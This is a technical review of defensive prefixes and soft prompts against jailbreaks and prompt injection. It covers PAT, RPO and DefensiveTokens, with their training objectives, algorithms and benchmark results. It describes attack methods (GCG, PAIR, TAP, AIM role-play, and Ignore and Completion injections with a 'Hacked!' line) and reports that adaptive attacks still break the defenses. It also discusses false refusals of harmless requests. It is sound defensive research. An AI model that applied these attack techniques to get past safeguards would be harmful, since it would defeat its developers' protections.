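# Defensive soft prompts and optimized guard prefixes for language models

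## Frozen models, prompt vectors and the attacks they are meant to stop

A defensive prefix is a short run of optimized tokens or numerical vectors that a developer adds to a language model's input, next to the user's text, so that the model resists malicious instructions. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed. Most of these methods date from 2024 to 2026. Researchers have tested them mainly on open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with the commercial models of late 2026.

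The appeal of a defensive prefix is largely practical, because developers can choose whether to use it. When a company instead retrains a model to resist attacks, every developer who builds on that model gets the same fixed balance between caution and usefulness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. A developer whose system reads untrusted web pages puts five trained vectors in front of the input, while a developer who handles only trusted text leaves them out and uses the original model.

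### How a few extra rows reach the whole input

To turn text into numbers, a language model first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), then looks each one up in a table with one embedding per vocabulary entry. An embedding is a list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an applied paper that reuses DefensiveTokens. An input of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows and *e* columns, where *e* is the length of an embedding.

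These rows then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one and mixes a weighted sum of their contents into it. Chat models run from left to right, so no position draws on anything that comes after it. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, write the dependence compactly:

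$$h_i = \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,\, h_{<i})$$

Here $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $h_i$ is the model's internal activations there, $h_{<i}$ is the activations at all earlier positions, and $\phi$ is the frozen weights. The activations at rows placed at the front of the input are part of $h_{<i}$ for every later token, including every token of the response, so five or twenty rows can shift the behavior of a model with billions of weights.

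Position matters for the same reason. A prefix before the user's text changes how the model processes that text, but the prefix's own activations are the same whatever the user writes. A suffix after the text can attend to it but cannot change the activations of anything before the suffix. The model processes the attacker's tokens and the defender's through the same attention, and nothing in the architecture gives either priority, so training has to teach the model to prioritize the defender's.

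### Prompt tuning

The standard way to train such rows came out of ordinary task adaptation and had nothing to do with security. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted one large model to serve many tasks without a separate retrained copy for each. They put *p* trainable rows in front of the *n* embedded rows of the input, which gives

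$$[P; X] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

and adjusted only $P$, by gradient descent, to make the correct answer *y* more probable:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid [P;X])\big]$$

Training still backpropagates the gradient through the whole model, but it leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. A prompt of five vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 20,480 trained values, compared with 11 billion weights in the largest model tested, a version of Google's T5.

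At that size, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but it lagged on smaller models. The largest model did well even with a single trained row, and using more than 20 rows helped little at any size. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that adapt models by training few parameters, likewise reports that prompt tuning matches full retraining at about 10 billion parameters. Most defense experiments use models close to that size, which is mildly encouraging, though SuperGLUE doesn't test resistance to attacks. Lester and colleagues also trained each prompt for a single task, while a defensive prefix has to work with whatever instructions users give.

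Vectors trained this way, known as soft prompts, need not match any entry in the vocabulary table. Because text prefixes consist of vocabulary tokens, every text prefix is also a point in the space of soft prompts, and the best soft prompt of a given length can fit its training data at least as well as the best text of that length. A closer fit to the training attacks may not help against an attack absent from the training data, however, so it doesn't follow that control through vectors will always beat control through text, as *Soft Begging* (2024), an early proposal for soft-prompt defenses, conjectures. Soft prompts also can't be pasted into an interface that accepts only text, and they are hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues found their trained prompts uninterpretable beyond traces of the words used to initialize them.

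Text prefixes need a different training method because a token cannot move a little in the direction of a gradient. Gradient-guided token search uses the gradient to pick, for each position, the vocabulary tokens whose substitution looks likely to lower the loss. It then computes the true loss for a random sample of those swaps and keeps the best one. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), considers swaps at all positions together, while the earlier AutoPrompt worked on one position at a time. GCG began as an attack, used to find strings that get a model to answer harmful requests. Two defenses run the same kind of search to find strings that make the model refuse. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), and *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against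 Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduced Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO).

### Who the attacker is

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack arrives in outside data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an algorithm to solve a problem stated in a separate data field, where someone has planted a line telling the model to hand over code it wrote for another person. Agents give attackers more places to plant such lines because they read websites, files and emails on a user's behalf. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) report in *SecOPD* that even models trained specifically to resist injection still had attack success rates near 100% when the attacker adapted to them. Their own weight-training method reduced the rate to 9.0%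 on a model with 27 billion parameters.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. The research literature does too. Mo and colleagues, for example, list prompt injection among hand-written jailbreaks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces injection to developers who join their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the output as if a firm boundary had separated them, which current models do not enforce.

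A prefix should learn to make the model refuse a jailbreak, but to answer an injected prompt as if the planted line were not there. The planted instruction may be harmless, such as a common test line that orders the model to print "Hacked!", so learning to refuse dangerous requests does not teach a model to ignore it. Conversely, a prefix that makes the model follow the user's instruction over any in the data is not designed to stop a malicious user.

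### What the numbers count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that succeed, so lower is better for the defender. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts a jailbreak as successful if the response contains none of about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal". This test counts gibberish as a successful attack and an apology followed by full instructions as a failed one. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with apologies, as well as refusals worded in ways that phrase lists did not cover, and uses a safety classifier for harmful requests instead.

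On one injection benchmark, Chen and colleagues check whether the response begins with "hacked". They try several wordings of the attack and report the highest success rate. On other benchmarks, they ask GPT-4o whether the response followed the planted instruction. An attack counts as successful even if the model also completes the user's task. Attack success rates are rarely comparable across papers, so comparisons within a single paper deserve more weight.

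False refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, are the most common side effect of jailbreak defenses. Zheng and colleagues measured them for ordinary hand-written safety prompts on eight open chat models of 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions using the same verbs, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding Meta's standard prompt only raised its false refusals, from 4% to 21%. On Mistral-instruct-v0.1, the same prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 65% to 20% and raised false refusals from 0% to 5%. Any result for a defensive prefix therefore depends heavily on how cautious the model already was.

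### The game between attack and defense

Several of these defenses borrow from adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers as a game with two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$. The inner part is the attack, which searches an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\delta$ to an image *x* with correct label *y* that makes the classifier's loss *L* as large as possible. The outer part is the defense, which picks weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that change. If the loss is low for the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ works. The defense therefore depends on the inner search finding something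 close to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues searched by repeatedly stepping the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back inside the allowed set. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small color photographs.

In the prefix version, the defender can move only $P$. Zhou and colleagues' objective, with $P$ written out, is

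$$\min_{P}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(P,\tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(P,x')$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of jailbroken versions of a harmful request *x*, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is low when the harmful answer is likely, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}$ is low when the refusal is likely. Two things have changed since the image case, and both weaken the guarantee. The allowed set is no longer a small neighborhood of the original input, since a jailbreaker may rewrite anything up to the length limit. And the attacker now minimizes a loss of their own instead of maximizing the defender's. The input that makes one particular harmful answer most likely need not be the one that hurts the defense most, because a model can also comply in words that neither loss tracks.

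The inner attack is also slow when it has to search over tokens. It can instead perturb embeddings directly, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes as significantly faster. It is less obvious why resistance to perturbed embeddings should carry over to real text. The same paper offers a proof that it does for a simplified model, a linear transformer on regression tasks.

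Yang and Liu's robust prefix-tuning is the forerunner of the defenses here. It protected a text classifier built on GPT-2-medium by tuning an extra prefix for each batch of test inputs to pull the model's activations back toward those of correctly classified training examples. On movie-review sentiment, it raised accuracy against universal triggers (one adversarial string in front of every input) from 5% to 86% and left accuracy on clean text unchanged at about 92.5%. Accuracy against the same triggers stayed at 5% with a comparison prefix trained against perturbed embeddings, and that training completed only 20 passes over the data in the time ordinary training took for 100.

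### The main methods

Current defenses differ in what they train, whom they defend against and whether they run an inner attack during training. Besides PAT, RPO and DefensiveTokens, there are three main ones. In Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), Zheng and colleagues train a continuous safety prompt. The other two methods compute new vectors for every request. *Sysformer* (2025) recomputes the vectors of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. DDPO, which Obidov, Yu and colleagues present in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026), inserts a single vector at an intermediate layer.

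| Method | What training yields | Target | Inner attack during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT (Mo and colleagues) | Text prefix | Jailbreaks | Yes, an attack string updated in alternation with the prefix |
| RPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Text suffix | Jailbreaks | Yes, the strongest jailbreak from a set, chosen anew at intervals |
| DRO (Zheng and colleagues) | Fixed vectors | Harmful requests, including jailbreaks | No, prepared harmful and harmless questions |
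| *Soft Begging* | Fixed vectors | Injections and jailbreaks | No, prepared clean and corrupted prompts |
| DefensiveTokens (Chen and colleagues) | Fixed vectors | Injections | No, prepared injections |
| *Sysformer* | A module that computes vectors per input | Harmful requests, including jailbreaks | No, labelled prompts |
| DDPO (Obidov and colleagues) | A module that computes one vector per input | Jailbreaks | No, labelled prompts |

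Only the text methods in this table train against a live attack. That is a little odd, because a defender who already works with continuous vectors could run the faster embedding-space attack. Defenders may be cautious partly because Yang and Liu's baseline was slow and only partly successful. Distillation avoids attacks during training almost by definition. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains soft prompts to reproduce the safety benefit of a guard model, a separate model that screens for unsafe content, while using fewer resources at run time.

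PAT's training produces a prefix of 15 ordinary vocabulary tokens, found by gradient-guided token search, so Obidov and colleagues rightly class it with the discrete methods. It is often grouped with soft prompts, partly because its name and its inventors' phrase "prompt tuning" suggest one. Because the prefix is text, a developer can put it in front of a closed commercial model that accepts only text, which is impossible with a soft prompt.

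## Training a text prefix against an attack that is optimized alongside it

PAT and RPO both search for defensive tokens from the ordinary vocabulary while the attack keeps changing. Mo and colleagues published PAT and Zhou and colleagues published RPO at NeurIPS 2024, and both groups worked with the open chat models of that time. The two most relevant here are Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained heavily to refuse harmful requests, and Vicuna, an older model with little safety training.

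PAT is the simpler design. It has one attack string and one defensive prefix, and training updates them in turn.

### Two strings with opposite targets

A training input in PAT consists of the developer's 15-token prefix, then a harmful request, then a 20-token attack string that stands in for whatever a jailbreaker might append. Mo and colleagues took 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. They used the same prefix and attack string for all 25, so neither can be fitted to a single request.

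Each request has two target responses: a compliant opening for the attack string, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", and a refusal for the prefix. Mo and colleagues collected the refusals by giving the model each request without the attack string and recording its answer. The prefix therefore learns to restore the refusal the model would have given without the attack, which only works if the model refuses the request in the first place.

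A prefix trained only on harmful requests could meet its training objective by making the model refuse everything. To prevent this, Mo and colleagues added 100 ordinary questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of real Bing search queries, each with a normal answer as its target.

Write $d$ for the prefix, $a$ for the attack string, $g$ for a harmful request and $q$ for an ordinary question. The loss for a target response $y$ is $\mathcal{L}(\cdot, y) = -\log p(y \mid \cdot)$, which is small when the model is likely to produce $y$. The two players then solve

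$$a^\star = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathcal{L}\big([d;g;a],\, y_{\text{comply}}\big)$$

$$d^\star = \arg\min_{d}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big([d;q],\, y_{\text{answer}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}\big([d;g;a],\, y_{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

where the number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary answers count against refusals. Both lines use the gradient-guided token search of GCG, and one round of training goes as follows.

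1. With the prefix fixed, the search computes the gradient of the attack loss over the 25 harmful requests and shortlists the 256 most promising vocabulary tokens for each of the 20 attack positions.
2. It draws 512 candidate attack strings, each differing from the current one in a single token, computes the true loss of each, and keeps the best.
3. With the new attack string fixed, it makes a similar shortlist for the 15 positions of the prefix.
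4. It draws 512 candidate prefixes and scores each on the combined loss, using the 25 attacked requests and a fresh sample of 25 ordinary questions. The best candidate becomes the new prefix.

After 100 rounds the developer throws the attack string away and puts the prefix in front of every user message.

With 15 prefix positions and 256 shortlisted tokens for each, there are 3,840 possible single-token swaps, and each round tries at most about 13% of them. The published algorithm computes the gradient in step 3 from the refusal loss alone and uses the ordinary questions only in step 4. A token that would improve ordinary answers but not refusals is therefore unlikely to be shortlisted.

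### The defense loss in numbers

In an invented example with one harmful request and one ordinary question, the model with the current prefix gives the target refusal with probability 0.10 and the target answer with probability 0.50. The search has found two candidate replacements. Candidate A makes the refusal much more likely but lowers the probability of the ordinary answer to nearly zero. Candidate B raises the refusal's probability less but barely lowers the answer's. Real probabilities would be much lower than these, because the probability of a long response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

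| Prefix | Probability of the ordinary answer | Probability of the refusal | Loss at $\alpha = 0.3$ | Loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 2.14 |
| Candidate A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For candidate B at $\alpha = 0.3$, the ordinary answer contributes $0.3 \times (-\ln 0.45) = 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.24$ and the refusal contributes $0.7 \times (-\ln 0.40) = 0.7 \times 0.92 = 0.64$, for a total of 0.88. The search picks B. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the ordinary answer has little weight, so the search picks A, a prefix that would ruin the model for normal use. The choice switches at $\alpha \approx 0.16$. Both candidates beat the current prefix at either setting, so a developer can't tell from a falling loss which kind of improvement the search has found.

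### Why min-min and not min-max

Mo and colleagues call PAT a min-min problem because each player minimizes a loss, but they write of "min-max formulations" when describing their experiments on commercial models. The distinction matters because the guarantee behind adversarial training applies to the min-max version.

A strict min-max attacker would look for the string that makes refusal least likely, while PAT's attacker looks for the one that makes a particular compliant answer most likely. Suppose one attack string lowers the probability of refusal to 0.10 but raises the probability of the compliant answer only to 0.02, because the model now mostly produces off-topic text. Another string leaves refusal at 0.40 and raises the compliant answer to 0.50. The strict attacker would choose the first string, and PAT's attacker would choose the second, which should worry a developer more because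 it gets the harmful answer half the time.

So the min-min version seems like the better model of a jailbreaker. Its price is that the defender loses the worst-case bound.

The search does not fully solve either half of the problem. PAT's attacker gets one batch of candidate swaps before the prefix changes again, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave GCG 500 optimization steps per request to attack a finished system. PAT's attack string carries over from round to round, so it accumulates progress, but the prefix keeps changing. Only the current string enters the loss, so a later swap could undo the prefix's resistance to strings from earlier rounds.

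### Results against attackers who do not know the prefix

In their main experiment, Mo and colleagues trained one prefix for Vicuna-7B and another for Llama-2-7B, and tested each on the model it was trained for. They assumed that the attacker cannot see the prefix, arguing that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge is an ideal but too demanding as a practical goal. For two of the attacks, they optimized the attack strings on the unprotected model and then tried them on the protected one.

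The PAT experiments used five attacks. GCG, the attack PAT trains against, searches for an attack string. The version of AutoDAN tested also does this but adds a loss term to keep the string readable. ICA puts five examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request. In PAIR, a second language model (here GPT-4) rewrites the request over several attempts. TAP organizes these rewrites as a tree and prunes the weak branches.

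On Vicuna-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8%. The rate fell from 92% to 1% for GCG, 72% to 5% for AutoDAN, 56% to 0% for ICA, 79% to 1% for PAIR and 55% to 2% for TAP. On Llama-2-7B, the average fell from 32.6% to 0.8%. Training used only GCG strings, so the drops on ICA, PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are ordinary readable text, are better evidence that the prefix generalizes to other attacks.

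The table compares PAT with the other defenses in the same experiment. MT-bench tests multi-turn conversation in eight areas, such as writing, math and coding, with scores up to 10. Here it measures how much each defense reduces a model's ordinary ability.

| Defense | Vicuna-7B: average ASR | Vicuna-7B: MT-bench | Llama-2-7B: average ASR | Llama-2-7B: MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 6.55 | 32.6% | 6.75 |
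| Perplexity filter (rejects improbable text) | 52.4% | 6.52 | 25.4% | 6.73 |
| Self-reminder (hand-written safety prompt) | 70.8% | 6.58 | 1.4% | 6.60 |
| ICD (an example refusal in the prompt) | 16.8% | 6.43 | 1.2% | 5.98 |
| SmoothLLM (randomly altered copies of the input) | 24.8% | 4.55 | 2.2% | 5.81 |
| DRO | 10.0% | 6.45 | 1.0% | 6.23 |
| RPO | 9.2% | 4.98 | 2.6% | 6.05 |
| SafeDecoding (changes how the model picks tokens) | 4.2% | 6.63 | 0.8% | 6.07 |
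| PAT | 1.8% | 6.68 | 0.8% | 6.78 |

PAT's advantage is clear on Vicuna but small on Llama-2, where SafeDecoding matches its attack success rate and even a hand-written safety prompt of a few sentences lowers the average to 1.4%. PAT stands out on Llama-2 for its conversation score, since every other defense that got below 3% lost at least 0.15 points on MT-bench. PAT's scores are slightly higher than those of the undefended models, but this is probably noise. Mo and colleagues give no error bars, saying that the variation is very small and repeated runs are expensive.

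The self-reminder row for Vicuna looks wrong because its rates match those of the undefended model to the percentage point for all five attacks. A safety prompt could have no effect on one model and block nearly all attacks on another, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

Mo and colleagues also checked ordinary ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. According to their conference slides, PAT had the second-best MMLU score among the compared defenses on the open models. A prefix trained on Vicuna models lowered MMLU scores by 3.8 points on GPT-3.5 and 1.5 points on GPT-4.

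Mo and colleagues' way of counting successful attacks may make PAT look more effective than it is. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, they search the responses for refusal phrases, and their list includes "Hello", "It seems" and "As an", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. Phrase matching is also known to count an apology followed by compliance as a refusal, which favors a defense that trains the model to apologize. For PAIR and TAP, a GPT-4 judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and anything below 10 counts as a failed attack. But the judge reads the whole response, and PAT's attack success rates of 1% to 2% under the judge suggest that its measured protection doesn't come only from the phrase list.

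The malicious inputs for both training and testing come from AdvBench, so the experiment tests the defense against new kinds of attack better than against new kinds of harmful request. The low attack success rates hold only while the prefix stays secret, since Mo and colleagues found much higher rates on Vicuna when the attacker could optimize against the prefix.

### Prefix length and the weight on ordinary answers

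Mo and colleagues varied the prefix length on Vicuna-7B and measured attack success for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, together with MMLU. Longer prefixes lowered attack success toward zero, but a very long prefix also lowered the MMLU score. They guess that a long prefix adds redundant information that doesn't help in ordinary conversations. Another possible reason is that a longer prefix gives the search more room to fit the 25 harmful requests, at the expense of inputs that the 100 queries used in the search don't represent. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

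Lowering $\alpha$ made the model more robust and less useful, as in the invented example above. Mo and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness previously found in adversarial training of image classifiers. The near-zero loss of usefulness in the main results therefore seems to depend on a well-chosen $\alpha$, and a developer who wants more robustness than the default setting provides will probably have to accept a less useful model.

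MMLU and MT-bench are poor tests for false refusals because they consist mostly of exam questions and everyday tasks, few of which resemble harmful requests. PAT's training has the same gap because its ordinary questions are search queries. A refusal-trained prefix would wrongly refuse questions like Zheng and colleagues' example about capturing precious moments with a camera, and these two benchmarks would barely detect the problem.

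### RPO: choosing among several attacks

Zhou and colleagues describe PAT as concurrent work and argue that training on GCG alone may limit how well a defense transfers. They assume an attacker who can try different kinds of jailbreak until one works, so they train against a set of attacks and use the search to select the most damaging one for each request.

The RPO paper calls its objective minimax, but as written, it is a minimization inside a minimization, like PAT's. The defender's only loss term is the refusal loss, so RPO trains on no ordinary questions.

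The attack set contains GCG, PAIR, and AIM, a popular hand-written role-play prompt that tells the model to act as an amoral character in a story by Machiavelli. Training runs for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, using 25 instructions from AdvBench. It starts from a string of 20 defensive tokens, which go after the user's input as part of the system prompt at run time.

Zhou and colleagues reselect the attacks every 50 steps, about ten times over the whole run. For each instruction, they generate a new GCG attack and a new PAIR attack against the model with the current defensive tokens in place, while the AIM text stays the same. GCG runs for several iterations until it breaks the current defense or uses up a fixed budget. They then compute the attacker's loss for each kind of attack and replace the instruction with the version that has the lowest loss. The jailbroken instructions then stay fixed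 for the next 50 steps while the search improves the defensive tokens one swap at a time, with 256 shortlisted tokens per position and 64 candidates per step.

This is adversarial training because the attacker's loss includes the current tokens. Otherwise the defense could keep training against a jailbreak it had already learned to resist. One weakness is that the selection rule ranks attacks by the likelihood of a single target answer. A role-play prompt may get the model to comply in character, in words quite unlike that target. It would then have a high loss and seldom be selected, even if it works well in practice. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each attack was selected.

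### What the theory of RPO covers

Zhou and colleagues also prove several statements about RPO. They replace the two losses with a single reward, high for responses that people would approve of, which the attacker lowers and the defender raises. This is a true max-min game, and so it differs from what the algorithm optimizes. Let $\mathrm{Diff}$ be the drop in attack success rate that the defense brings. For an attack known in training, the drop on $n$ training instructions $X$ is close to the drop on the whole population $P$ that they come from:

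$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Diff}(X) - \mathrm{Diff}(P) \ge \epsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The bound is weak for the experiment's 25 instructions. For a shortfall of 10 percentage points or more ($\epsilon = 0.1$) it is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, and it falls below 5% only for shortfalls of about 25 points or more. It also applies to the ideal solution of the simplified game, whereas the real search returns 20 tokens chosen using those same 25 instructions.

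Their result for unknown attacks has a more basic problem. The formula scores the defended model under the training attack but the undefended model under the new attack, so the calculated benefit of the defense grows as the new attack gets stronger. In the text they conclude the opposite, that a stronger attack may degrade the defense, which is surely right. Because the formula contradicts this, the case for RPO against unseen attacks has to rest on experiments.

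### RPO's results on Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues tested RPO on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviors, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge whether each attack succeeded. On Llama-2-7B, the model RPO was trained on, PAIR's success rate fell from 4% to 0% and GCG's from 2% to 0%, while AIM's was already 0%. They describe this as the first time a model was fully robust on the benchmark. The claim is accurate, but Llama-2 left almost nothing to improve, since only about 6 of 300 attacks had succeeded against the undefended model and SmoothLLM reduced that to about 2. The larger drops in their paper, such as PAIR's from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, come from models on which the tokens had not been trained.

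HarmBench is a harder test. Its 400 behaviors include kinds that don't appear in the training instructions, such as copyright infringement. Zhou and colleagues chose the six text attacks with the highest average success on HarmBench.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | In RPO's training set? | ASR without defense | ASR with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 31.9% | 6.7% |
| PAIR | Yes | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| TAP | No | 9.1% | 7.8% |
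| Few-shot examples | No | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | No | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 3.2% |

About two thirds of the average improvement comes from GCG, which was one of the training attacks. Among the unseen attacks, the few-shot and persuasion attacks stopped working, TAP's success rate barely fell, and AutoDAN's was already zero. The difference between TAP and PAIR is curious because the two attacks are closely related and PAIR was used in training. A suffix that had learned to resist rewritten requests in general should have lowered TAP's success rate by more than 1.3 points.

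GCG's starting success rate on the undefended model is 31.9% on HarmBench and 2% on JailbreakBench, a sixteenfold difference for the same attack on the same model. A claim that a defense "reduces attack success to 0%" therefore means little without the starting rate. The AutoDAN figures for PAT and RPO concern two different attacks. Zhou and colleagues use the name for a method that evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, while Mo and colleagues use it for the gradient-based search described earlier.

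The defensive tokens reduced Llama-2-7B's ordinary ability only slightly. Its MT-bench score fell from 6.18 to 6.05, and its MMLU score stayed at 46%. Zhou and colleagues report no unnecessary refusals on harmless prompts, although training had included no such prompts. They suggest that the tokens only strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse, which fits their observation that defensive tokens are easier to find than attack strings.

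Sometimes the model responds to the defensive tokens as if the user had typed them. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model commented on an apparent typo in the latter part of the message before answering the question. This happened mainly with short instructions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers add the tokens only to longer queries, because strong attacks tend to be long. An attacker who learned of this rule would try to keep the jailbreak short.

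They also note that RPO does not usually make a model fully robust. They did not develop it for models that process images, for agents, or for failures such as deception and malicious code generation. They expect that publishing the defense may prompt stronger attacks that break it.

### The two designs compared

PAT and RPO both start with 25 harmful requests from the same source and use nearly the same token search, but they differ in the rest of the method.

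| | PAT | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Before the user's message | After the user's message |
| Length | 15 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Attacks in training | GCG | GCG, PAIR and a hand-written role-play prompt |
| Change of attack | One update per round | New selection every 50 steps |
| Attack string | One for all requests | Chosen separately for each request |
| Ordinary questions in the loss | Yes, weighted by $\alpha$ | No |
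| Length of training | 100 rounds, 512 candidates each | 500 steps, 64 candidates each |

In theory, RPO has the stronger inner attack because its attacks are more varied and fit each request individually, while PAT's single string has to work on all 25 requests at once. But PAT's attack changes more often, so the prefix has less time to overfit to one version of it.

Only Mo and colleagues compared the two defenses directly, and PAT did better than RPO on both models. On Vicuna-7B, the ICA and PAIR attacks each succeeded 18% of the time against RPO, but 0% and 1% of the time against PAT. If that result holds up, variety in training attacks mattered less than Zhou and colleagues expected. However, Mo and colleagues invented PAT, and Zhou and colleagues had optimized their suffix on Llama-2, where attack success rates against the two defenses differ by less than two percentage points. Both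 defenses looked weaker in a later re-test by Obidov and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method.

The evidence that RPO harms ordinary ability is more consistent. Mo and colleagues found that it lowered Vicuna-7B's MT-bench score from 6.55 to 4.98, and Zhou and colleagues themselves found a drop from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna-13B. The size of the drop is uncertain even for a single model. Both groups report 6.05 for Llama-2-7B with RPO, but one reports 6.75 for the undefended model and the other reports 6.18, so the drop is either 0.70 or 0.13 points.

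The obvious explanation for PAT's better scores is its loss term for ordinary questions, but the position of its tokens could also explain them. RPO puts unreadable tokens between the user's question and the model's answer, and the cat example suggests that models notice them there. Neither group trained a suffix with the extra term or a prefix without it, which would have separated the two explanations.

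## Training continuous vectors on prepared attacks

Chen and colleagues train the few vectors in DefensiveTokens by ordinary gradient descent on data in which they have already planted injections. Unlike PAT and RPO, the method needs no attacker during training.

### Loss and training data

The company that provides the model adds a few new special tokens to its vocabulary, five by default, and trains only their embeddings $t$. It uses the prompt-tuning loss of Lester and colleagues unchanged,

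$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid [t; x])$$

where $x$ is the embedded input and $y$ the target response. At run time the vectors go in front of everything else, ahead even of the marker that opens the input.

This loss has no term specific to attacks, so the vectors can learn to resist injections only from the pairs of inputs and targets, which Chen and colleagues build as follows.

1. They take 51,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with sample answers, and replace each sample answer with the undefended model's own response to the same input.
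2. They leave half of the examples as they are.
3. In the other half, they plant an instruction in the data part of the input, using two kinds of injection equally often. The target is still the response the model gave to the clean input.

The recipe comes from StruQ, an earlier defense that trained the model's weights. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which reimplements DefensiveTokens, describes the two kinds of injection as Ignore and Completion. An Ignore injection tells the model to disregard its previous instructions and do something else. A Completion injection contains a fake answer to the user's task, so that the task looks finished, followed by a new instruction.

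Suppose a user asks the model to correct the grammar of a paragraph about a marathon, and someone has added a line to the paragraph ordering the model to print "Hacked!". The target is the corrected paragraph the model would have written without that line. A refusal or a warning about the attack would score badly.

The clean half of the data limits the damage to ordinary use. The vectors start as random numbers, which probably disturb the model's answers at first, and the clean examples push those answers back toward what the model would have written without them. The targets are the model's own responses, since training on Alpaca's sample answers would also teach the vectors to imitate Alpaca's style. Chen and colleagues call using the model's own responses crucial for keeping the model useful, and they did the same for the weight-trained defenses in their comparison.

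Fixing the attacks in advance allows a broad training set. DefensiveTokens trains its vectors on about 25,000 injected examples, compared with PAT's 25 harmful requests, but the injections never adapt to the vectors. As this difference would suggest, the vectors did well on TaskTracker, a set of 31,000 injection cases worded differently from the training examples. The attack success rate there averaged 0.24% over four models, about the same as with weight-level training. Attack strings optimized against the vectors still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2% without a defense.

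### How many vectors a model needs

Chen and colleagues varied one design choice at a time on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with 208 injection cases, so each successful attack adds 0.48 percentage points to the attack success rate. Every injection in this test is the "Hacked!" order in one of three wordings: Ignore, Completion or both combined. If the original training data used the templates named in the reimplementation, the test's instructions are new but their templates appeared in training.

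To measure usefulness, they had GPT-4o compare the model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and report how often the smaller model won. Each table cell gives the attack success rate first and this win rate second.

| Model | No vectors | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% / 26.5 | 1.0% / 27.2 | 0.5% / 27.0 | 0.5% / 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% / 29.1 | 0.5% / 28.4 | 0.5% / 28.5 | 0% / 29.0 |
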